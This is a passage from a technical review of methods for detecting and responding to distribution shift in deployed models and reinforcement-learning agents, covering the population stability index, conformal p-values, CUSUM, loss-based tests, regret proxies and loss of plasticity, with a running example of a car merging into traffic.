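where $q_j$ is the share of applicants in bin $j$ when the bank built the model and $p_j$ is the share now. This is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. A value below 0.1 counts as no real change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and anything higher may mean rebuilding the model.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Lewis, who did not derive them from error rates or from a tolerable amount of harm. They have spread well beyond banking, and Alibaba Cloud gives the same thresholds in *Population Stability Index*, the documentation for a tool on its machine-learning platform. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) reports that a high index value at a US bank can lead to an internal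 investigation or an audit by the Federal Reserve.

The index is a reasonable measure of the size of a shift. If a normally distributed variable moves by $d$ standard deviations and the bins are narrow, the index is about $d^2$. A value of 0.1 then corresponds to a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.25 to half a standard deviation.

The trouble is that random variation also raises the index, because it adds up differences in every bin and none of them can cancel. Du Pisanie and colleagues credit Yurdakul and Naranjo with showing that a rescaled index follows a chi-square distribution when nothing has changed. For $B$ bins and samples of $n$ and $m$, the index is approximately

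$$\left(\frac1n+\frac1m\right)\chi^2_{B-1}.$$

With ten bins, a chi-square variable with nine degrees of freedom averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 one time in twenty.

| Samples on each side | Average index without any change | Level that chance exceeds one time in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |

With 200 samples on each side, the index exceeds 0.1 about 35% of the time even if nothing has changed, so an engineer who checked the merging car's traffic this way would often investigate a shift that hadn't happened.

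One remedy, which du Pisanie and colleagues attribute to Yurdakul and Naranjo, is to use the levels in the last column as thresholds. But this turns the index into a significance test. With 10,000 samples on each side, an index of 0.0034 corresponds to a shift of about 0.06 standard deviations, and few banks would rebuild a model for a shift that small.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the index reaches 0.25 when a bank compares a sample with fixed reference shares in ten equal bins. With samples of 50 borrowers, it did so 24% of the time even when the population had not changed. When the population had shifted by an index of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. The large samples gave the answer the rule intends, since it calls for a rebuild only at 0.25, though Potgieter and colleagues count this as a failure to detect a moderate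 shift. The fixed thresholds are mainly a problem with small samples. With large ones, the remaining question is whether 0.25 is the right point at which to rebuild.

Their own method starts from a tolerance $\delta$, the largest acceptable change in any bin's share. The alarm goes off only if the data would be unlikely under every shift within the tolerance, so the threshold adjusts to the sample size without becoming sensitive to trivial changes. If the default rate within each bin stays the same, a shift within the tolerance changes the overall default rate by at most $\delta$ times the sum of the bins' default rates. For five bins with default rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 15%, a tolerance of 5 percentage points limits the change to 1.5 percentage points. No measure of the bins' shares can detect an increase in the default rate within a bin.

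### Conformal calibration

Embedding distances have no established thresholds like 0.1 and 0.25, and their scale can change whenever somebody retrains the encoder. Conformal calibration sets a threshold from the scores themselves, so it works for any score, including an anomaly score for a robot's camera images.

Suppose the engineer computes the scores of 99 familiar inputs that played no part in building the detector. When a new input arrives with score $s$, its conformal p-value is

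$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of held-out scores}\ge s}{100}.$$

If the new input comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred. It therefore has a 5% chance of being one of the five highest, in which case $p$ is at most 0.05. So an alarm that goes off when the new score exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99 has a false-alarm rate of 5%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

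This argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the hundred scores is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive moments of a drive are not, because each depends on the one before. If all 99 scores come from one quiet morning, an ordinary evening may set off the alarm repeatedly. The engineer can instead compute one score per episode, because whole episodes are exchangeable if they start independently and neither the environment nor the policy changes. This requires 99 episodes instead of 99 moments.

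The 5% is also an average over possible held-out sets, as Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *WATCH*. With 99 independent scores, the threshold set from any one held-out set will usually have a false-alarm rate between 2% and 10%. The smallest possible $p$ with 99 scores is 0.01, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would require at least 9,999 scores.

The guarantee applies only when nothing has changed, so it doesn't ensure that the alarm will detect a shift or that a detected shift is harmful. If an engineer replaced the embedding distance with a random number, the false-alarm rate would still be exactly 5%. With a real distance, the person standing next to Majumdar and colleagues' robot could set off the alarm even though the robot worked about as well as before.

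### CUSUM and the delay before an alarm

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a car that checks 1,000 inputs will get about 50 false alarms. Raising the threshold reduces them, but small shifts then rarely produce a score high enough to exceed it. A better approach is to add up weak evidence over many steps, which is how the cumulative sum method, CUSUM, works. At each step it updates a running total:

$$C\leftarrow\max(0,\;C+y-k),$$

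where $y$ is the new measurement's deviation from its old mean, in standard deviations. The alarm goes off when $C$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Before a shift, $y$ averages zero, so subtracting $k$ keeps the total near the bottom. After an upward shift larger than $k$, the total tends to rise. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, $k$ is 0.5 and the total then rises by 0.5 per step on average, so it reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten steps.

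JMP, a statistics package, compares this setting with an older method that raises an alarm whenever a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from the mean. The table shows the average number of steps before an alarm.

| Size of shift (standard deviations) | Single measurements | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |

CUSUM has fewer false alarms and detects both shifts about four times as fast.

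A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real alarms later. Gary Lorden gave this trade-off its standard form in 1971. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains, the aim is to minimise the worst-case average delay among all methods whose mean time between false alarms is at least $\gamma$. When $\gamma$ is large, the shortest possible delay is roughly

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})},$$

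a result that *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) also attributes to Lorden. CUSUM achieves this delay if one knows both distributions. For a normal variable that shifts by $d$ standard deviations, the KL divergence is $d^2/2$.

| Mean time between false alarms | Delay for half a standard deviation | Delay for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 55 steps | 14 steps |
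| 10,000 steps | 74 steps | 18 steps |
| 100,000 steps | 92 steps | 23 steps |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 5 steps to the delay for the larger shift, while halving the size of the shift quadruples the delay. The formula is only roughly accurate. For JMP's 465 steps between false alarms, it gives delays of 49 steps for the smaller shift and 12 for the larger, somewhat longer than the calculated 38 and 10.4.

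In Tomashevskiy's adjustment-speed experiments, the traffic regime lasts two steps on average. A detector with 10,000 steps between false alarms could detect a change within two steps only if the shift were about three standard deviations or more. For smaller shifts, the regime will usually have changed again before the alarm goes off.

KL divergence has a precise use as a measure of shift size because it determines how soon an engineer can detect the shift. But a harmless shift can set off an alarm sooner than a dangerous one.

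### Tests for a rise in loss

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor the model's loss instead of its inputs. They use labelled data collected before deployment to compute an upper confidence bound on the original average loss. As new labels arrive, they update a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance the user chooses, such as 5 percentage points of accuracy.

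Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance that their method ever raises a false alarm is below a fixed limit, however long the model runs. An ordinary confidence bound would not give this guarantee, because it is valid only for a single look at the data. They showed this by simulating coin tosses and updating an ordinary bound with a 10% error rate as the data came in. The share of runs in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon exceeded 10%.

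In a trial on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only one distortion consistently set off the alarm. That distortion moved the digit within the image, which looks to a person like the least serious of those tried. On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the test monitored how often a set of candidate labels contained the right one, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently set off the alarm. With enough data, a test for changes in the inputs would have detected all three.

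*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method whose detection delay is shorter when the loss rises more. It therefore flags serious harm sooner, whether the inputs have changed a lot or a little.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks the average loss since deployment, so when conditions keep drifting, a long period of low loss can hide recent harm. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate for 1,000 steps and then a 20% error rate, and the alarm level is 10%. The average reaches 10% only after another 500 steps, even if the engineer knows every loss exactly. After 10,000 steps at 5%, it would take another 5,000. To avoid this delay, the engineer can start a new test at every step and act on the first alarm from any of them, but the guarantee then becomes a minimum average time between false alarms.

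Collecting labels takes the most effort, though they may arrive late and need not cover every input. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number required by letting a second model label most of the data. The method computes the average loss using these synthetic labels, then corrects it by the difference between the losses under true and synthetic labels on a few inputs that have both. The correction removes the bias even if the second model is poor, although the method then saves less time.

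Zhang and colleagues ran a test on images with gradually increasing noise, where each step supplied one true label and 15 unlabelled images. The average loss passed the permitted level at step 600. The alarm went off at about step 760, compared with about step 800 when they used only the true labels. A method with no true labels had not raised an alarm by the end of the experiment, and they say such methods also rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. Raising the alarm about 40 steps earlier is useful, but a delay of about 160 steps is still long, particularly as they permitted a false-alarm probability of 25%.

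Rewards can take the place of labels for an agent, but its average reward can change even in a stable environment if the agent is still learning. To separate the effects of learning from changes in the environment, Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate what one fixed policy would have earned in both an earlier and a later batch of experience, giving more weight to the action sequences that policy would have been likely to choose. A statistical test compares the two estimates, CUSUM adds up the results, and an alarm resets part of the learning algorithm so that the agent adapts faster. The fixed policy has to resemble both of the policies that collected the data. In a simple one-state task, the test's false-alarm rate was 5% with a well-chosen fixed policy and 17% with a poorly chosen one.

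None of these tests measures regret. They raise no alarm if a better policy becomes available while the old one earns as much as before, and they can raise one when traffic becomes too dense for any policy to do well.

### Weighted conformal martingales

Prinster and colleagues' system, WATCH, raises an alarm only if a simple adjustment cannot account for the shift. It builds on conformal p-values, which are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 as long as the data remain exchangeable. A gambler could start with one unit of money and multiply it at each step by $1.5-p$, where $p$ is the next p-value. The money grows if small p-values are common, and twelve p-values of 0.02 in a row would turn one unit into about 110. If the data remain exchangeable, the expected amount stays the same from step to step, which makes it a martingale. The chance that it ever reaches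 $c$ units is then at most $1/c$, so an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off.

An ordinary test of this kind detects any departure from exchangeability that affects the scores, including harmless ones. WATCH also monitors the inputs alone. When they shift, it estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and weights the held-out examples accordingly. For example, if a hospital's patients become younger, a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, may not need retraining, because its held-out data already include young patients. But if a new microbe makes children unusually ill, the model's errors on children no longer match its earlier ones, and reweighting cannot correct for that.

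Prinster and colleagues tested this on survey data about medical spending, where they changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended, but the ordinary test raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. When they instead changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes in three datasets, WATCH raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

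The faster alarms come partly from a different criterion. Because WATCH also bets on large p-values, it can raise an alarm when errors become smaller than expected, so an alarm does not prove harm. Its main test needs the true outcome for every case, and only the test on inputs works without labels. A car that predicts the next traffic state can observe the true outcome a moment later without separate labeling, but a wrong prediction does not necessarily mean a bad decision.

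WATCH comes closer than the other tests to showing whether a system can recover unaided, but it checks only one kind of recovery, in which the prediction intervals are adjusted and the model stays the same. Its false-alarm guarantee also requires that new data not depend on the order of past data. Prinster and colleagues left this condition out of their original theorem and found the omission when they reviewed the theory with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 5. For an agent, the condition usually fails within an episode, because the next state depends on the latest one. As with simple conformal calibration, treating each episode as one case may solve this.

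### Thresholds based on cost

Even a perfect test for harm leaves open how sure one has to be before acting. This depends on the cost of missing a harmful shift, $C_M$, and the cost of a needless update, $C_U$. If the probability of a harmful shift is $p$, waiting has an expected cost of $pC_M$ and updating has an expected needless cost of $(1-p)C_U$. An update is therefore worthwhile when

$$p>\frac{C_U}{C_U+C_M}.$$

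If a missed shift costs 50 times as much as a needless update, the engineer should act at a probability of just 2%.

Setting a threshold for a score also requires knowing how common harmful shifts are. Suppose 1% of checks take place after a harmful shift, and the score follows $N(2,1)$ in those checks and $N(0,1)$ in the rest. Bayes' rule then gives the best threshold for each ratio of the loss from a missed shift to the loss from a false alarm.

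| Cost of a missed shift relative to a needless update | Best threshold | False alarms | Missed shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 50 | 1.34 | 9% | 26% |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 56% | 2% |

The conventional 5% false-alarm rate corresponds to a threshold of 1.64. This threshold is close to the best choice if the loss from a missed shift is 50 times the loss from an update, but if the two losses are equal, it leads to more than five times as much loss as the best threshold. When a missed shift could lead to a collision and an update only means driving cautiously for a minute, the engineer should accept alarms that are usually false.

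Costs can also determine the threshold for CUSUM. SAS, a maker of statistical software, calls this the economic design approach and lists it alongside choosing a run length or an error probability. Let $L$ be the loss per step while the old policy remains in use after a harmful shift, and let harmful shifts occur at a low rate of $\lambda$ per step. With a mean time of $\gamma$ between false alarms, the average cost per step is roughly

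$$\frac{C_U}{\gamma}+\lambda L\,\frac{\ln\gamma}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

which is lowest when $\gamma=C_U D_{\mathrm{KL}}/(\lambda L)$. If a needless update costs as much as 20 steps with an outdated policy, and a shift of one standard deviation occurs every 1,000 steps, the best $\gamma$ is 10,000. Doubling the loss per step halves this to 5,000 but shortens the delay only from about 18 steps to 17. If the engineer misjudges the costs by a factor of two, the delay therefore changes little, though the number of false alarms changes a good deal.

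Banks can allow for costs more simply. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a test based on the largest relative change in any group's share of applicants. The bank sets a lower threshold for models that could lose it more money. It can also leave out groups it would never lend to, since errors about them cost nothing. The merging car's engineer could similarly leave out situations in which every action is equally safe.

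All these calculations need an estimate of $L$, the harm a missed shift would do, which cannot be determined from the size of the shift. If the old policy is still the best one available, $L$ is zero and no shift is large enough to justify an update.

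## Simulation experiments relating measured shift to lost reward

In a simulator, an engineer can change the environment by a known amount, run the old policy and record how much reward the policy loses. Repeating this for many changes gives a curve of lost reward against shift size, which the engineer needs to set a shift threshold based on lost reward. Researchers have found strong relationships between the two within single environments, but the curve varies across environments and learning methods.

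### Predicting regret without training a new agent

Calculating regret requires the return of the best policy for the new environment, and finding that policy usually means training a new agent for every change. In *CHIRPs*, Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues (2024) looked for a quantity that rises and falls with regret but is easier to compute. They call it a change-induced regret proxy.

They first rescale regret so that it lies between 0 and 1:

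$$\frac{J_{M'}(\pi^*)-J_{M'}(\pi)}{J_{M'}(\pi^*)-J_{M'}(\pi^-)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the best policy for the old environment, and $\pi^*$ and $\pi^-$ are the best and worst policies for the new one. If the best possible return is 100, the worst is 20 and the old policy gets 60, the scaled regret is 0.5. Scaling the regret lets us compare changes that alter how much any policy can earn, such as a wall that blocks a rewarding goal. But the result depends on how bad the worst policy is. If the merging car can only go ahead of the lorry for a return of 10.00 or behind it for 9.99, going behind has a scaled regret of 1. If the car can also crash for a return of −1,000, going behind has a scaled regret of about 0.00001.

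The proxy is the Wasserstein distance between the outcomes (next state and reward) of the same actions in the two environments. Estimating it involves taking the same action from the same state in both environments, for a sample of states and actions. The estimate seems to pool the outcomes from all these situations before comparing them. If so, swapping the effects of steering left and right could leave the distance near zero, because the same outcomes would still occur, even though the policy would have to reverse its steering.

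Birkbeck and colleagues began with a 20-by-20 grid in which an agent walks to a goal. The grid has 324 cells inside its walls and four possible moves from each, so calculating the exact distance requires 1,296 comparisons. Estimates from 15 randomly chosen comparisons had almost no average error. They then used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as turning a dial or unlocking a door. Its states and actions are continuous, so nobody can list them all. Instead, they picked target rewards at random and searched for states and actions that produced them, so that the sample covered both good and bad situations. The resulting estimates had a 14% smaller standard deviation than those from uniform sampling, and each estimate took about ten seconds with 50 sampled states.

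This works only in a simulator that can start from any state. For a physical robot, Birkbeck and colleagues suggest using the transitions it experiences, but the estimate would then depend on which states the robot's policy visits.

On the grid, the distance had a correlation of 0.875 with scaled regret across 10,500 variants with different starting points and goals. The Meta-World experiment used 200 agents, 20 trained on each of ten tasks, and added growing errors to their observations and actions to imitate worn sensors and motors. The correlation there was 0.60. A straight line would therefore account for about 77% of the variance in scaled regret on the grid, but only 36% in Meta-World. The Meta-World figure is lower partly because the relationship is curved. The rank correlation, which allows for this, was 0.70. The robots also tended to either succeed or fail completely, so similar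 distances went with very different losses.

Total loss occurred at a much smaller distance in Meta-World than on the grid. To make the two comparable, Birkbeck and colleagues fitted a calibration curve for each that converts distance into expected scaled regret. A third environment would need its own curve, and fitting one requires the same resource-intensive measurements of regret that the proxy was meant to replace. Fitting a curve is worthwhile if the engineer expects many similar changes in one environment.

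Birkbeck and colleagues also used the distance to decide which tasks should share a policy. They measured it between all pairs of the ten Meta-World tasks, grouped tasks that were close together, and trained one policy per group. They compared this with an older method in which the agent learns by trial and error which of its policies to use for each task. When the agents met each task once, for 700,000 steps, the grouped agent had 912 successes in regular tests on all ten tasks, against 697 for the older method. When the task had a 10% chance of changing after every episode, the grouped agent's success rate was 79.7%, against 64.7% for the older method.

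This makes the distance useful, but it is weaker evidence that the distance predicts regret. The older method was also flawed. In one example with six policies, it never settled on the sixth for any task, because the other five were already ahead and it rarely tried the sixth. A comparison with randomly chosen groups would show how much of the gain comes from the distance. The correlation of 0.60 also came from worn sensors and motors within each task, whereas the grouping relied on distances between tasks.

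### Why a symmetric distance cannot match regret

The Wasserstein distance from light traffic to dense traffic is the same as from dense to light, but the regret can be very different. Suppose the merging car has three options with these returns:

| Traffic | Quick merge | Cautious merge | Staying on the slip road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Dense | −50 | 8 | 0 |

A car trained in light traffic merges quickly. In dense traffic this earns a reward of −50, the worst available, when the best is 8, so its scaled regret is 1. A car trained in dense traffic merges cautiously and earns 9 instead of 10 in light traffic, so its scaled regret is 0.1.

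Birkbeck and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Calibration can't remove it, because a calibration curve predicts only one loss for each distance. The best compromise here is to predict a loss of 0.55 in both directions, which is wrong by 0.45 each time.

KL divergence is asymmetric, so $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})$ might correctly be larger for the move from light to dense traffic than for the reverse. But it would also be large if the new traffic contained unfamiliar, harmless situations, such as more lorries in the far lane. The measure has to take the policy into account to get the direction right reliably.

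### A traffic light trained on one hour

Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, tested a shift that occurs every day. They simulated a junction in Orem, Utah, using real vehicle counts, and trained an agent to control its traffic lights. The training data covered 3,978 vehicles from 7 to 8 a.m. on a Tuesday. They then tested the agent on three later hours of the same day.

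To measure the shift, they divided the traffic into eight phases, which are groups of movements such as turning left from the north, and calculated each phase's share of the vehicles. They call their measure the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, but their formula takes the largest change in any single share instead of the largest gap between cumulative distributions. That is probably better here, because the phases have no natural order and the cumulative gap would depend on the order in which they were listed.

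| Hour | Distance from training hour | Share of vehicles that got through | Average travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 98% | 74 s |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 89% | 221 s |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 70% | 315 s |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 66% | 635 s |

Throughput falls as the distance grows. But the last two hours have almost the same distance, even though the travel time is twice as long in the evening. The hours also differ in the number of vehicles, which the distance does not measure.

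Tonguz and Taschin therefore varied the shares and the number of vehicles separately. With the number of vehicles fixed, throughput again fell as the distance grew. With the shares fixed and the number of vehicles ranging from 2,000 to 7,000, throughput was highest at about 4,000, close to the training volume, and fell on both sides. Travel time was lowest at about the same volume and rose on both sides. The measured distance was zero in all the tests with fixed shares, so it did not reflect the change in volume.

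The two sides of the U probably have different causes. With 7,000 vehicles, some of the delay may be congestion that no policy could prevent, so the regret may be small. With 2,000 vehicles, the junction is easier to manage and a suitable policy should let at least as large a share through, so the loss is probably mostly regret. Training a new agent for each volume would settle this, but Tonguz and Taschin tested only the original agent.

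Across 91 combinations of traffic volume and distance, increasing the distance by 0.02 raised travel time by an average of 42%, and adding 500 vehicles raised it by 76%. The paper suggests that a transport department could stop using the agent at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles.

This threshold may depend on how the scenarios were constructed. At a distance of 0.02, the absolute changes in all eight shares added up to about 12 percentage points. If one phase had gained two points and the others had lost two between them, the total would have been only 4. At a distance of 0.12, the total was about 24, the minimum for that distance. So the first step changed many phases a little, while the larger ones mostly changed a single phase. A distance of 0.02 that came from one phase alone might reduce reward less.

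The curve also underestimates travel time in the real hours. If each 0.02 multiplies travel time by 1.42, travel time in the evening hour should have been about 250 seconds, but it was 635. By the same kind of calculation, about 800 extra vehicles would explain the difference.

### The same shift under three learning methods

Two agents that face the same change can lose very different amounts of reward. Wibowo and colleagues used three standard methods to train agents to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. DQN learns the value of each action and reuses stored experience. A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly from recent experience, and PPO also limits the size of each update. After 250 episodes, the researchers changed one of their five sources of shift and let the agents keep learning for another 150.

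They summarise each response in a shift adaptation score. Let $Z_{\text{pre}}$ and $Z_{\text{post}}$ be the average success rates before and after the shift, and $Z_{\text{end}}$ the success rate at the end. Let $g$ be the rise from the lowest point to the end, and $\tau$ the share of the period after the shift that the agent needs to get back to 90% success. If it never gets there, $\tau$ is 1, and if it had nothing to recover from, $\tau$ is 0. Then

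$$\bar Z=Z_{\text{post}}+\frac{1-Z_{\text{post}}}{2-Z_{\text{post}}}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}}),\qquad \mathrm{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{\bar Z\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\tau(1-g)(1-Z_{\text{end}})}.$$

For example, when the obstacles started to move, DQN's average success rate fell from 0.958 to 0.804 and ended at 0.912. Recovery took 61% of the available time, and the rise from the lowest point was 0.252. These values give $\bar Z=0.829$ and a score of $0.870/1.040\approx0.84$.

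| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting side of the grid | 0.449 | **0.716** | 0.569 |
| View displaced by one cell in each direction | 0.530 | 0.578 | **0.733** |
| Action values or scores rounded | 0.756 | 0.736 | **0.777** |
| Obstacles move | **0.837** | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Rewards | **0.657** | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Moving obstacles were the easiest change for DQN and the hardest for PPO. The displaced view had the opposite effect, and PPO scored well above DQN. Any distance computed from the two environments alone is the same for all three methods, so it can't predict these differences between them. Wibowo and colleagues ran each condition only five times and warn that several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The difference of 0.45 between DQN and PPO for moving obstacles is harder to dismiss.

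The score has a weakness for safety purposes. If two agents have the same averages, final success rate and recovery time, the one that fell further scores higher, because its rise from the lowest point is larger. For example, if both have $\bar Z$ and $Z_{\text{end}}$ at 0.8 and neither gets back to 90%, an agent that fell to 0.2 scores 0.74, while one that fell only to 0.7 scores 0.68.

The researchers report the immediate effect of each shift separately, but in this experiment that measure is not very informative. They measured success as a moving average over 50 episodes, so a single episode can change it by at most 0.02. When the starting side changed, DQN's average drop was 0.02, the largest possible despite its small size, which means that DQN failed the first episode in all five runs.

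Success rate also differs from regret, most clearly when the rewards change. The new rewards are −0.1 for a move and 1 for the target, so a path of more than ten moves loses more reward than the target gives. If an agent can avoid that loss by standing still, doing so may be the right response, even though it lowers the success rate.

How much an agent loses at first is also a poor guide to how easily it recovers. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that applies 42 kinds of change to simulated robot-arm tasks. It fine-tuned a leading robot policy, π0.5, on eight training tasks with ten demonstrations each, then tested it on other tasks. An obstacle in the arm's path and a changed camera calibration had both caused severe losses, but the same amount of training raised the success rate from 20% to 96% with the obstacle and from 8% to only 21% with the changed calibration.

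### Measuring change in the agent's behaviour

A measure of shift can account for the policy by comparing what the agent does before and after a change. In *A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) turn each trajectory (a sequence of states, actions and rewards) into an embedding. After every round of training, they compute the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings from that round and the previous one.

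They set the threshold with a permutation test, the same kind of shuffling that shows whether an MMD value exceeds chance. If the shuffled sets are rarely as far apart as the original ones, the method concludes that the environment has changed. It then trains the policy to maximise

$$\text{reward}-W(\text{current},\text{last})+\delta\,W(\text{current},\text{old}),$$

where each $W$ is a distance between sets of trajectories. The first distance keeps each update small, and the second pushes the agent away from how it behaved before the change. The strength of the push, $\delta$, is the distance measured when the change occurred. A larger measured shift therefore leads directly to a stronger push towards new behaviour.

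Liu and colleagues tested this in four scenarios of the video game Doom, changing the lighting, the textures, the number of enemies or the shape of the map. They scored detection by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were real with the share of changes that were caught, and is 1 for perfect detection. Their method scored between 0.78 and 0.95. It scored lowest in a corridor with fewer enemies, a change that had less immediate effect on what the agent did. The same test with KL divergence scored between 0.50 and 0.70. The researchers attribute these lower scores to trajectories that barely overlap before and after a change.

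That corridor is also an example of regret without a drop in reward. Agents without an adaptation method kept playing as before and gained nothing from having fewer enemies, while the adaptive agent reached a higher reward.

Trajectories also change when the policy changes, even if the environment stays the same, so detection is easiest after the agent has settled into stable behaviour. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of changes in one scenario from two to nine, the F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.56, and they suggest that the agent no longer had time to settle between changes.

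Their results do not establish that a larger distance requires a larger policy change. When they varied $\delta$ by hand in two scenarios, reward peaked within the range the method had chosen and fell when they forced a larger policy change. This shows that the automatic values were reasonable, but a well-chosen fixed value might have worked as well. A better test would be a large visual change that barely affects the best action, like the person standing next to Majumdar and colleagues' robot. If such a change altered the embeddings, the method would push the robot away from behaviour that still worked.

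### Loss of plasticity

The reward an agent loses after a shift can also depend on how long it has been training, because its network may gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is a decline in performance on what the network has already learned.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called Rainbow on five Atari games in a fixed cycle, with 20 million frames per visit. Each time it returned to a game, it learned more slowly than before, and it usually ended the visit with a lower score. In some games it eventually stopped improving. Forgetting alone can't explain this, because an agent that had forgotten everything could relearn each game as quickly as on its first visit.

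The switch from one game to the next is the same in every cycle, so any distance between the two environments stays constant, but the network changed. In Alien, its weights moved less with each visit even though its prediction error remained large, and fewer of its units were active. A small change in weights could therefore mean either that little adaptation was needed or that the network could no longer adapt.

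Milder shifts had mixed effects. Abbas and colleagues trained an agent on a repeating cycle of modes within a single game and found clear loss of plasticity in Breakout. In Freeway the agent recovered faster on later visits, and in Space Invaders it continued to do well in all but one mode. The worst losses in Breakout were in modes that changed how the player controls the ball, but they note that similarities between modes are hard to judge in advance.

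In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant to walk and changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. Standard PPO performed well until the first change and then got progressively worse. PPO collapsed even when the friction stayed constant. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then fell, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. Two remedies largely preserved PPO's ability to adapt. One penalises large weights, and the other continually resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values.

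However, a later shift does not always lead to a greater loss of reward. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on three simulated control tasks with different amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. Noise could speed up the loss in harder tasks and slow it down in easier ones. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports that networks in supervised learning largely kept their plasticity when tasks changed gradually instead of abruptly. A gradual shift can therefore leave a network better able to adapt to the next shift than an abrupt one of the same total size.

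Tomashevskiy's adaptation capacity is estimated from shifts that the agent has recovered from in the past, so the estimate will be too high if the agent has since lost plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) points out that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown, which makes it hard to check for it directly. An engineer could instead periodically give a copy of the agent a standard shift in simulation and measure how long it takes to recover.

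### From controlled changes to natural ones

The main advantage of simulation is that it can isolate the cause of a loss, because researchers can repeat the same run with and without a shift, which they can't do on a real road. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) run two copies of a trained agent with the same random seed in a deterministic simulator. The copies behave identically until the researchers introduce a shift for one of them, so any later difference in reward is an effect of the shift.

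A simulator also lets researchers increase a change step by step, but they have to choose what to increase, and natural shifts may not resemble their choice. For example, Birkbeck and colleagues imitated wear by adding errors to observations, while a real sensor may get stuck at one value. The timing of a change can matter too. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one robot policy succeeded 57% of the time when an object's target position changed before the task began, but only 29% when it changed during the task.

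Natural shifts often change several things at once, as the evening traffic in Utah did. In the benchmark's tests, five policies faced combinations of changes that they could handle separately. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 70% of the time under one change and 94% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 66% of the time under both. Its actual success rate was 12.5%, and the other four policies did about as badly. Since the benchmark has eight test tasks, 12.5% could mean that OpenVLA-OFT always succeeded at one and always failed at the other seven, so the combination may have made some tasks close to impossible. But if the tasks were still feasible, curves measured for each change separately would have badly underestimated the lost reward.

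## Simulation experiments with forecast contexts

If traffic gets heavier every weekday at five, the merging car can change how it drives before its rewards fall. Some methods act on such patterns by extrapolating how well a policy will perform, and others by inferring the hidden context and predicting its next value. Both approaches work well in simulations where the environment changes smoothly or in a cycle. Tomashevskiy's design for the merging car also uses a forecast to judge whether the agent can adapt in time, but the evidence for that step is much weaker.

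### Extrapolating a policy's performance

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, introduced an algorithm called Prognosticator, which never measures the shift at all. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a few episodes, and store each action, its reward and the probability with which the policy chose it.
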